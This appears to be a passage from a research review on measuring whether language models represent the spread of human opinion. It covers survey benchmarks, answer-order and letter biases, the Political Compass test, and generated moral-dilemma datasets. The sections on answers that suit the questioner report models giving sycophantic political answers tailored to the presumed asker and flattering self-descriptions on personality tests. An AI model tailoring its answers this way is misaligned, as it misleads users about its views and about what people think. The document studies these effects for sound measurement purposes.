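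*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models, which anyone can download, on GlobalOpinionQA. When the prompt mentioned only the country, the average Jensen–Shannon distance was between 0.32 and 0.42. Having a model write several viewpoints for each of many demographic groups, then averaging the answers, reduced the distance to between 0.27 and 0.29. Weighting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population. If the simulated groups were accurate, using their real shares should have helped, so either the simulated opinions or the estimated shares must be inaccurate.

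Their version of the dataset has 2,088 questions and 28,763 question-country pairs, covering 131 countries. The average question therefore has answers from only about 14 countries. Two countries' average scores may be based on largely different questions, which makes country rankings less informative than they look.

### Three ways to get a distribution

Instead of reading token probabilities, a researcher can sample many answers to the same question or ask the model to state percentages. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists an early example of repeated sampling, in which researchers drew 1,000 answers per question from GPT-3.5 and compared them with surveys from 65 nations.

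Token probabilities and repeated sampling can give nearly the same results. If a model replies with a single letter, sampled according to its probabilities, the share of each letter in a thousand replies will match those probabilities apart from chance variation. Sampling measures something different when the model writes out its reasoning or a free answer first. It also works when a company doesn't reveal the probabilities.

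A model's stated percentages can be more accurate than the probabilities it assigns to each answer. Meister and colleagues told models the bias of a coin and asked for a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to "H" and "T" were badly wrong, even though the right figure was in the prompt. The models did much better when they stated the percentages or wrote out 30 flips in one reply.

The researchers then compared the same three methods on opinions. They took 100 questions each from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, and added a new collection in which 346 people said how likely they were to read books from a set of 235. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers.

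| Model | Token probabilities | String of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic's Opus | not tested | 0.325 | 0.226 |

A uniform guess scores 0.36, so GPT-4 appears worse than uniform guessing by the first method and fairly well informed by the third. In the middle column, each answer can depend on those the model has already written, so the method is not repeated sampling. That column also includes some sampling noise, since even 30 answers drawn from the true human distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average.

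One problem with token probabilities is that they are too concentrated. Researchers can flatten them by raising the temperature, a setting that spreads probability more evenly without changing which answer comes first. This cut GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, but Llama's only from 0.495 to 0.469. Overconfidence seems to account for most of GPT-4's error, while Llama probably also favoured the wrong answers.

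Meister and colleagues also had recruited workers guess a group's opinions on the US poll questions and the books. The workers' average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. The researchers were not impressed by GPT-4's lower error, because people's guesses about one another are not a sound basis for a social survey.

Stated percentages also did better in later comparisons. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, used 84 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 US adults. For each of 20 groups, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, either to answer 20 times as a member of the group or to estimate the group's percentages in a single response. The estimate was closer to the survey results in 77% of cases and needed a twentieth of the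 queries. The repeated answers varied far less than those of the survey's respondents.

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight methods over 32 million simulated answers from ten open-weight models. Having the model state percentages again matched groups' answers best. Making the model choose one of the valid options was the best method overall for predicting a particular person's answer. Letting it reason at length first did not consistently improve results.

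The result also depends on whether a model has had alignment training. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 Pew questions about the economy to compare three open-weight models before and after that training. In one test, the models answered in free text as interviewees, and an LLM judge sorted the answers into Pew's options. Average errors were 0.25 to 0.27 before alignment training and 0.37 to 0.46 after it. When the models were asked for percentages instead, the aligned versions did better in two of the three pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on percentages, had an error of 0.14, about half that of a uniform guess.

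In the sampled answers, the earlier versions also shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70% of their real size, while the later ones roughly doubled them. An assistant that plays a Republican may thus give more partisan answers than most Republicans would, even if it can estimate the party's opinions quite well.

### Knowing the split and answering in proportion

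Asking a model to state percentages is the best way to find out what information it has about public opinion. Hu and colleagues did this with assistant models and found that accuracy correlated strongly (0.94) with scores on a hard exam of general knowledge and reasoning. But distributional pluralism concerns the answers a model gives, which may differ from its estimate of public opinion, as in the car-free streets example.

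*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found that the percentages a model states often don't match its token probabilities. The researchers asked three open-weight models for the views of particular countries on World Values Survey questions. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability.

They also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the three datasets that Meister and colleagues had used. Across all six models, the average error was 0.29 for stated percentages and, by their figures, 0.51 for token probabilities. GPT-4.1's token probabilities were 0.58 away from people's answers, no better than GPT-4's. Token probabilities were too concentrated, with an average normalised entropy of 0.32 against 0.75 for human answers, while stated percentages were slightly too even, at 0.85.

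The evenness can make a model look better than it is. By its stated percentages, the open-weight model OLMo matched Mongolia better than it matched 64 of the 66 countries and regions in the survey, although it had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread widely over the options, so even a guess that gives every option the same percentage has an alignment of 0.863 with them, compared with OLMo's 0.888. The high rank is therefore little evidence of what the model knows about Mongolia.

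Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions, with weights that mostly preserve the model's top answer. The mixture had an average error of 0.34, and its entropy was close to that of people's answers. It may be useful for simulating a plausible poll, but it is harder to interpret as a measurement, because the model neither answers in those proportions nor gives them as its estimate. For an evaluation, it seems better to report both original distributions and to base any claim of distributional pluralism only on the model's answers.

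Even token probabilities show only which letter a model would pick if it had to pick one. Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained to avoid taking sides rarely refused to answer in this format, with refusal rates as low as 1–2%. They left open whether the models would express the same opinions in a conversation.

### What polls offer

A good poll's main advantage is that it describes a known population. Pollsters start from a sampling frame, a list or procedure that reaches nearly everyone in that population, such as a register of addresses. If they select people from it at random, each person has a known chance of being included, and the pollsters can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the truth. *Anamnesis* (2026) describes Pew's panel as nationally representative of US adults, with about 2,500 to 11,000 respondents in each of the three waves it used. People who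 comment on a forum have selected themselves, so researchers have no comparable way to work out whom they represent.

Pollsters then weight the answers to correct for groups that respond less often, but they can only weight by traits they know about. If older people who refuse to take part hold different views from older people who agree, weighting by age won't correct the resulting bias. Gong and colleagues note that refusals have risen sharply and that pollsters find it harder to reach everyone equally, so this advantage is shrinking.

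Poll questions are also carefully prepared by experts, who choose the topics and try to remove ambiguity from the wording. Pew shows some scales in reverse order to a random part of its sample, so that a preference for the first option doesn't skew the overall results. A researcher who gives a model only one order loses that protection. Santurkar and colleagues, however, repeated their analysis with the options rearranged.

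Polls also record respondents' traits in more detail than most other sources of opinion do. A large sample lets researchers combine these traits, as Gong and colleagues did with race, gender and ideology in the Cooperative Election Study.

Finally, pollsters repeat their surveys, so each set of opinions has a date, and new surveys provide answers that existing models can't have seen in training. Ahnert and colleagues used the 2025 German election because most of their models were older than the survey. Grief-Albert and colleagues, by contrast, compared models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025 with answers from 2019. Some of the error they measured may therefore reflect a real change in what Americans think.

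## Why survey answers can mislead

Pollsters' precautions against wording and order effects don't fully work for language models, whose answers can also change with details that most people ignore, such as the letter in front of an answer option.

### The order and letters of the options

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter. Americans split about evenly on some of these questions, such as their sex, and nearly all give the same answer to others, such as whether they gave birth in the past year. Each model's answers were about equally spread out on both kinds of question, so they seemed to depend little on the question's content.

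A preference for the letter A was part of the explanation. The researchers defined it as

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

where k is the number of options and P(A) is the model's average probability of picking the letter A over all orders of the options. Each answer takes its turn at A, so a model that reacted only to content would pick A 1/k of the time and have an A-bias of zero. A model that always picks A on a four-option question has an A-bias of 0.75. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in the smaller ones. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, swapping "male" and "female" could turn an apparent surplus of one sex into a surplus of the other.

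To remove the effects of answer order, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over many orders. Models without instruction tuning then gave every answer nearly the same share, whatever the question. A model can produce this result without weighing the options evenly. If it always picks A, and each of four answers is labelled A in a quarter of the orders, each answer averages 25%.

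A model that spreads its answers almost evenly across the options will appear to represent whichever group is most evenly split. Suppose renters divide 30–25–25–20 percent over four answers and homeowners divide 60–20–15–5. A model that gives each answer 25% has a total variation distance of 0.05 from the renters and 0.35 from the homeowners, although it has no information about either group. Even a real lean towards homeowners could go unnoticed. If the model's answers are a mix of 80% uniform guessing and 20% homeowners' opinion, they divide 32–24–23–21. Their distance is then 0.28 from the homeowners and only 0.03 from the renters.

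This may explain some of what Santurkar and colleagues found with OpinionQA. The groups that the untuned models matched best, such as people with low incomes and political moderates, gave the answers closest to an even split. People over 65 and widowed people, whom every model matched poorly, gave the answers furthest from it. Census questions ask for facts about a person, which a model doesn't have, but when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on the opinion questions behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, models again looked most like the groups with the most even answers.

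Instruction tuning did bring answers closer to the census in models with more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but even GPT-4, which came closest to people, was nearer to the census than to a uniform guess on only 6 of the 25 questions. Assistants whose answers are too concentrated should not show the artefact in the same way. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to match a larger number of groups on questions that divided people more, whereas a near-uniform model would do best on those questions. Comparing each group's answers with a uniform guess, as in the Mongolian example, exposes the artefact.

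The order of answer options still matters in later models. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models 62 World Values Survey questions, 25 times in each of several versions. All nine favoured the last option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. This does not necessarily contradict the preference for A, because a model can favour both a letter and a position, and the two studies obtained answers differently. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the size of such biases as well established and their direction as disputed.

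An average can stay stable even when the order of the options changes individual answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examined how often a model declined to answer questions about social bias. Using one fixed order misstated the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the items when the options were reordered. *Stance Drift* (2026) reports that reversing the options changed its overall score only from 0.570 to 0.584, which is good evidence that the overall score is stable but weaker evidence about any single question. None of these newer tests averages current models' answers over many orders and compares them with a census, so it is still unclear how far the drift towards uniformity persists.

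### Having to pick an option

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 studies that gave the test to language models, 10 of which pressed the models to pick an option.

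The researchers then gave ten models the test without that pressure. Four of the models, including three versions of GPT, never picked an option, and the model that picked most often did so for about three-quarters of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the replies that didn't count as answers. In 63 the model argued for both sides, in 22 it argued for one side, and in only 6 did it refuse outright. A reply that sets out both sides may be just what Overton pluralism requires, but the test doesn't count it as an answer. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) points out that testers can't reliably place a model on a left–right scale if it argues for both sides, which gives them a reason to insist on a choice. But the resulting position describes how the model answers under pressure that most users don't apply.

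Small changes in wording also shifted the results. Röttger and colleagues tried ten versions of the opening question on the two most compliant models, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, depending on the wording, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. Each model's two most distant results were further apart than the test's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

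Next, the researchers asked the same two models to write out their opinion, for example as a blog post. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed in writing. No statement showed the reverse pattern, so the multiple-choice format probably encouraged agreement. The written answers weren't entirely free either, because the prompts required a clear stance. They still switched between agreement and disagreement depending on the wording, on 13 statements for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral.

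A tendency to agree matters more on an unbalanced questionnaire. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) coded the test's statements and counted 36 that lean right and 20 that lean left. They estimate that a model mildly agreeing with every statement would score about 0.26 to the right on a scale from −2 to 2.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent basis for large comparisons, citing evidence that models lean the same way across different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' results give this some support, since both of their models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every wording. The defence works if the aim is to find the direction of a lean, but it doesn't help much with distributional pluralism, where the exact shares matter.

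In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with data from 15 countries. They reversed the answer scale or had the models reply with a number instead of words. These changes often had a larger effect than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Which country a model most resembles could therefore depend on how the question is laid out.

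Khan and colleagues also revisited a claim by Mazeika and colleagues, who had concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when given a fifth, neutral option. This weakens the claim of a deep bias without refuting it. A developer may have trained the model to avoid ranking nationalities when it can, and the ranking it gives when it is forced to choose might still matter if it had to allocate something scarce. Khan and colleagues say that such surveys are not fundamentally invalid.

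### The letter, the written answer and the action

Researchers who read letter probabilities usually assume that the most probable letter matches the answer the model would write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *My Answer is C*, using six models and 414 OpinionQA questions. The letter and the written answer disagreed 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13% of the time for the largest. Many of the mismatches were refusals, and the smallest model declined to answer about half the questions in writing. The very low refusal rates that Santurkar and colleagues read from letter probabilities are therefore a poor guide to how often a model declines to answer in conversation.

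The letters were also easy to influence. When the prompt included a dummy question with "Answer: C" to illustrate the format, the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. Across ten orderings of the options, written answers were more consistent than letters for five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found written answers more robust, except in the one model whose letters matched its text. Mismatches between letters and text were less common in larger models, so they may be rarer in today's much larger ones, but researchers who rely on letters should compare a sample of them with the model's written answers.

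A written opinion may in turn differ from what the model does in a task. Economists distinguish between the preferences people state and those their choices reveal, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found substantial gaps between the values six models expressed and the actions they chose. The size of the gap varied by value, culture and topic.

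The measured gap also depends on which answers a model may give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. One ranking came from comparing the values in the abstract, two at a time, and the other from choosing between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose every time and about 0.7 when it could also answer "depends" or "equal" in the abstract comparisons. When models could give such answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many of them fell to zero or below.

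Part of the rise comes from dropping the neutral answers, which leaves only the clearer preferences, and there may be few of those. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, and in the abstract comparisons the models gave neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. A model that is neutral on 90% of the pairs leaves 12 comparisons, but linking 16 values in a single ranking takes at least 15. A low correlation may therefore mean that a model has few firm priorities, rather than that it acts against them. The dilemmas are also stories that a model wrote, so the "revealed" preferences are still hypothetical choices.

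### Answers that suit the questioner

People tend to give survey answers that others will approve of, a tendency psychologists call social desirability bias. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha and colleagues (2024) tested language models for this bias with a standard 100-item personality questionnaire, varying the number of items in each prompt. With more items per prompt, the models described themselves more flatteringly. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.20 standard deviations of human scores and Llama 3's by 0.98, both very large shifts. The researchers suggest that models recognise a personality test more easily when they see several items together. Answering items together may also let one answer influence the next, so recognition may not explain the whole shift.

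In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models play 50 invented personalities with known trait scores. The models answered a questionnaire once honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. The difference between the two sets of answers was consistently large when models rated one statement at a time. It shrank substantially when they had to choose which of two equally flattering statements fitted better, and the scores still largely matched the intended personalities.

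The method measures how far a model can shift its answers when told to, which may differ from how much its answers flatter it unprompted. It would also be hard to apply to political opinions. Researchers can match statements about character for desirability because most people agree that it is good to be reliable, but two opinions on abortion that seem equally respectable to one group may not seem so to another.

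On political questions, a model may adapt its answers to side with the user, a tendency called sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel tested six models for it, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 500 Pew questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. That figure fell to 14–43% when the prompt introduced the asker as a conservative Republican, and rose to 85–93% for a progressive Democrat.

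The researchers also asked the models who was probably asking these questions. In 94% of 353 replies, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format. In a separate test on the 30 most partisan questions, 75% of the time the models named the Democrats' preferred answer as the one the unnamed asker wanted to hear. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that tests of political bias partly measure how a model adjusts its answers to suit the presumed auditor.

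They make a strong case that models adapt to a stated identity, although introducing the asker as a conservative Republican may also have worked partly as an instruction to answer like one. It is less clear that models usually lean left because they assume an academic is asking. On the same 30 questions, presenting the asker as a retiree or an ordinary American moved the answers only about 0.03 to the right, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. If the models leaned left mainly to please an academic, presenting the asker as a retiree should have moved the answers more. The authors acknowledge that they haven't shown the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt. Still, a single poll score is a weak basis for predicting what a conservative user will read.

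### Faults that polls have with people too

The human answers used as a reference also depend on how pollsters ask the question. A list of options limits the views that people can express. *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (Schuman and Presser, 1981) describes an experiment that asked what children most need to learn to prepare them for life. About 61% of respondents chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list, but fewer than 5% gave an answer of that kind when they had to reply in their own words. Open questions aren't always better, because people may forget to mention something important to them that a list would remind them of. But a model that perfectly matched the answers chosen from the list would still be far from what people say unprompted.

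Other respondents have no settled opinion to report. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse compared interviews with the same Americans over several years. On a typical policy issue, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side two years later, compared with the ten expected by chance. Converse concluded that many people had been answering almost at random, and political scientists now call such answers non-attitudes. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability in people who do hold opinions, but on either explanation a single answer is an unreliable record of what a person thinks.

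Non-attitudes make the public look more evenly divided than it is. Suppose 60% of respondents have a settled view and split 80–20, while the other 40% pick one of the two answers at random. The poll will show 68–32. A model that answers in those proportions matches the poll but understates the agreement among people who have a view. The more people in a group guess, the closer its answers come to an even split, so a model that divides its answers almost evenly will look most representative of the groups with the fewest settled opinions.

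The wording of a question also affects people's answers. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this but judge models to be far less stable, a comparison that rests on earlier survey research because they didn't give their ten wordings to people. Models' biases can also differ from people's. People tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, so good survey design avoids yes/no and agree/disagree questions, as Braun notes in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). Braun found that this format changes models' answers too, but in English it pushed them towards "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong preferences for "yes" in some current models and for "no" in others. It also summarises an experiment on 2,578 pairs of survey questions, in which training on human feedback made models less sensitive to changes that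 bias people and more sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter, such as typing errors. A questionnaire tested on people may therefore need testing again on each model.

### What can be repaired

Changing the order of the options is the simplest fix. *GYROval* calls it the only workable one for models that are available only through a company's service and return only text, because telling a model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias. Four options have 24 possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so researchers usually have to sample them. Shuffling a scale from "very important" to "not at all important" would be confusing, so *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reverses the scale for half of the answers instead. In the small model it used, reversal moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the two directions cancels much of that effect but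 also hides it, so it is better to report the results for each direction as well.

Testing several paraphrases of each question shows how much a result depends on the wording. Rupprecht and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave an identical distribution of answers in more than half of cases after a change to the question or its options, while the smallest model did so in fewer than 5%. Combining a paraphrase with a reversed scale disrupted nearly all the models more than any single change, so testing each change separately can understate the problem. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to models, automates these checks by reordering options, replacing their labels and rewording questions. A person still has to confirm that each paraphrase means the same as the original, as Rupprecht and colleagues did. For political questions, Törnberg and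 Schimmel recommend also varying the identity of the asker.

Sampling many answers to each question also helps. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small models with World Values Survey respondents, using the average squared difference between their mean answers. Between countries, this difference ranged from 0.009 for the US and the UK to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. When Libovický had a Mistral model reason before answering and sampled its answers, its difference from the US was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When the same model always gave its most probable answer, the difference was 0.188. Libovický recommends dozens of samples per question.

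Comparing answers one question at a time cannot show whether a model reproduces the way people's opinions go together. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for instance, may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated how strongly each pair of answers was correlated, in people and across repeated runs of a model. On this measure, two countries differed by 0.64 to 0.95. The Mistral model that closely matched Americans on individual questions differed from them by 1.62, because its answers were too strongly correlated. Libovický therefore recommends checking these correlations alongside the usual distances.

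Finally, researchers can let the model reply freely and sort the replies into categories afterwards. Ahnert and colleagues found that this reproduced groups' answers well, though not as well as asking for percentages. Researchers need to check the sorting against human judgment. In Wang and colleagues' study, a small model classified only 35% of written answers correctly without special training, but 99% after training on about 1,000 hand-labelled examples. Of these fixes, only free replies can bring in a view the pollsters left off their list. That advantage is lost if researchers sort the replies back into the pollsters' options, or if the people they compare the model with did not also answer in their own words.

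## Invented scenarios and dilemmas

A poll might ask whether assisted suicide should be legal. A synthetic scenario instead asks what someone should do when their terminally ill mother, who is in constant pain, asks them to help her die. Scenarios like this are closer to how people ask chatbots for advice, which is one reason Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) built a test out of them in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They also doubted that questionnaires about a respondent's own traits and principles mean much when a model fills them in.

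### How researchers make scenarios

Writing each scenario by hand gives the researcher full control but is slow. Using a template is faster. For example, the template "You are a [nurse, teacher, soldier] and learn that your [brother, colleague, neighbour] has lied about [an illness, a debt]" produces 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 scenarios, though they all read alike. In most recent collections, a language model writes the scenarios and people check them.

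Scherrer and colleagues combined human writing with model generation. They started from ten moral rules proposed by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not break your promises". For the easy cases, GPT-4 wrote 1,142 scenarios in which one action keeps a rule and the other plainly breaks it. In one, a driver can either slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. After the researchers removed duplicates and three paid annotators voted on whether one action was clearly better, 687 low-ambiguity scenarios remained.

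For the hard cases, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios themselves, ten for each rule. They showed these five at a time to an older OpenAI model, which wrote 2,000 more like them. After reviewing them, the researchers kept 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, including the one about the dying mother.

They then tested 28 models, all now long out of date, on both sets, using three phrasings of each question and both orders of the two actions. Most models chose the sensible action in the easy cases and divided their answers in the hard ones. Seven models, including GPT-4, had clear preferences even in the hard cases, with an average split of roughly 80–20.

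### One dilemma from start to finish

Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 write nearly all the text of the dilemmas in *DAILYDILEMMAS*. They took short descriptions of everyday actions, such as eating a food you don't like, from an earlier dataset based on Reddit posts. They chose actions on which people were expected to disagree at least somewhat.

GPT-4 turned each action into a three-sentence dilemma. In one, you are a guest at a friend's house and your friend serves a dish you dislike. Your friend put a lot of effort into the meal, and you don't want to cause offence. Do you force yourself to eat it, or admit you don't like it?

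Next, GPT-4 wrote a story of about 80 words on how each action might turn out badly. If you eat the dish, you get food poisoning and your friend feels guilty. If you refuse, your friend is hurt and the friendship suffers. The researchers asked for bad outcomes because people tend to care more about losses than about gains, and because a story brings in more of the people whom the decision affects. GPT-4 then listed those people and gave each of them one or more values:

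| | Eating the dish | Admitting that you dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| You | Respect for others' effort, self-sacrifice | Honesty, authenticity |
| Your friend | Care, effort | Effort, vulnerability |
| Other guests | Observance | No value named |
| Health care providers | Professionalism, responsibility | Not mentioned |

GPT-4 produced more than 50,000 dilemmas in this way. The researchers dropped values that appeared in fewer than 100 dilemmas, which left 301 values. They sorted the dilemmas into 17 topics, such as family, work and religion, and took 80 from each topic for a final set of 1,360.

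When a model picks an action, the values linked to that action count as selected and those linked to the other action count as neglected. A model that eats the dish gains a point for care and loses one for honesty. Adding up the points over all the dilemmas gives the model's value preferences. After adjusting for how often each value appeared, Chiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo favoured truthfulness by 9.4%, while Mixtral 8x7B neglected it by 9.7%. But Mixtral answered only about three-quarters of the dilemmas, even when told that it had to choose, so some of the difference may come from the ones it skipped.

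The researchers also tried to steer GPT-4 Turbo by telling it which value to favour. When privacy conflicted with disclosing information, the model moved towards privacy whichever side it was told to favour. This looks like a failure of steerable pluralism, but it rests on few cases. Before any steering, the model's choices on this conflict had included only 14 relevant values, six for privacy and eight for disclosure.

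### Changing one detail

An invented scenario can be rewritten with a single change, so that any difference in the answers must come from that change or from chance. Psychologists have long used paired stories of this kind with people. In the dinner dilemma, a researcher could replace "your friend put a lot of effort into preparing the meal" with "your friend ordered the meal from a restaurant". Suppose 200 people judge each version, and two models answer both many times. These figures are invented:

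| Share who would eat the dish | Friend cooked | Friend ordered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Model A | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| Model B | 85% | 55% | 30 points |

On each version, both models have a total variation distance of 0.15 from people, so the usual score is the same for both. If the researcher pooled the two versions, Model A would appear to match people exactly, because people's average is also 55%. Comparing the versions shows that Model A ignores the friend's effort, while Model B gives it as much weight as people do but is more willing than people to eat in both versions. The difference between people's answers to the two versions is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error with 200 people per version is about 5 points.

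Changing one detail of an invented scenario may change others. A restaurant meal takes less effort than a home-cooked one but usually costs more, so a careful researcher might add a version in which the friend heats up a frozen dinner. Even so, invented scenarios allow comparisons that a forum post doesn't, because readers of the post see only one version of the events.

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) keeps the facts of each case fixed and changes the person judging it. Its 345 long, high-stakes cases come from websites on professional ethics and cover medicine, business, journalism and government. In one, a psychiatrist who treats transgender teenagers considers training to give hormone therapy. Few doctors in the area offer it, but his patients might hide their doubts from him if he also controlled their hormone therapy.

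For each case, GPT-4o identified the action in question, a value that supports it and a value that opposes it, and wrote 11 versions of a "Character A". People then checked and edited the output. In a case about therapy, one version puts better access to care first, another puts trust between therapist and patient first, and another holds the two equal. Some versions change their minds. The dataset has 3,795 perspectives, 11 per case.

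CLASH tests steerable pluralism, because the model has to say whether the character would find the action acceptable. The correct answer follows from the description, and three people who didn't know the intended answers agreed on them almost perfectly. When a character recognised both values but put one first, GPT-5 was right 95% of the time. When the character held the two equal, making "ambiguous" the right answer, GPT-5 was right only 24% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% and 51%. Two people who tried 50 of the cases were right about 93% of the time overall.

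Models also did poorly at tracking a character who went from favouring one value to valuing both equally. Across 14 models, accuracy averaged 43 points lower for the character's current view than for the earlier one. A test with only characters who clearly favoured one value would have missed both problems and made the models look good at taking on a perspective.

The scores may understate how well models handle ethics cases in general. Lee and colleagues tried ten cases from various websites on GPT-4o and kept only the websites where it scored below 60% on at least one type of character. They did this to avoid material that models had already seen in training, but the filter also favours cases that are hard for models.

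### Rare conflicts and fresh questions

Invented scenarios can cover rare dilemmas that a researcher relying on forum posts might never find. DailyDilemmas, for example, includes one about deciding which of two patients gets the last dose of medicine in a war. Researchers can also decide how many scenarios to devote to each kind of conflict, as Scherrer and colleagues did with ten handwritten examples per rule. However, an average score then no longer reflects how often these conflicts come up in life.

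Inventing scenarios also helps with contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test material. Scherrer and colleagues' scenarios have been public since 2023, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) still uses all 1,367 of them to measure how similarly two models answer. Newer models may have been trained on the scenarios and on earlier models' answers. Researchers can repeat the steps that generated a collection to make new items, then compare a model's results on the old and new items to see whether the old ones have become unreliable. But if the test compares models' answers with people's, they also have to collect people's opinions again.

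### What people would have answered

No one knows how opinion is divided on an invented scenario until someone asks people about it. In Scherrer and colleagues' high-ambiguity set, annotators marked which moral rules each action broke, but only the researchers checked that the choices were ambiguous. The researchers expected models to be undecided on these scenarios and treated a clear preference as something to explain.

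Without human answers, we can't tell whether a model's 80–20 split is too one-sided. If 80% of people would refuse to help the dying mother, a model that splits evenly misrepresents them. A hard dilemma need not divide people, since nearly everyone can agonise over it and still make the same choice. The researchers also recorded an even split whenever a model gave no valid answer to a particular phrasing, so the scores don't distinguish refusal from indecision.

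DailyDilemmas has no human choices either, and it records only one answer per dilemma from each model. Its results therefore show which values a model's choices favour, but they can't be used to measure distributional pluralism.

Researchers can get a real human reference for invented scenarios by asking people to judge them. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) put the same scenarios to four models and 30 Chinese university students, a small sample from a narrow group. If a population were evenly split on a scenario, the share in a random sample of 30 would differ from the true share by about 7 percentage points on average. Using models to simulate the human judges would cost less, but the reference would then be invented too.

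### Labels, context and the model that writes the scenarios

The value labels in DailyDilemmas are GPT-4's guesses about what is at stake. In the dilemma about eating a disliked dish, someone might eat it out of shyness or hunger, but a model that chooses to eat it is scored as favouring respect, self-sacrifice and care whatever its reasons. It is also scored as favouring professionalism, because GPT-4 generated a case of food poisoning and someone to treat it. "Effort" is attached to both actions, so it cancels out. It is therefore safer to say that a model chose to eat the dish than that it values care. Asking people and models for their reasons, and labelling those, would give better evidence of their values.

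People often disagree about such labels even when they work from a fixed list. In Scherrer and colleagues' study, all three annotators agreed on 83% of the rule violations in the easy scenarios but only 70% in the hard ones, the ones that matter for a test of disagreement.

Short scenarios also leave a lot out. The descriptions in the high-ambiguity set average 36 words, so a reader has to guess details such as how close two friends are or whether someone has broken a promise before. Two people who share the same values may then disagree because they imagined different situations.

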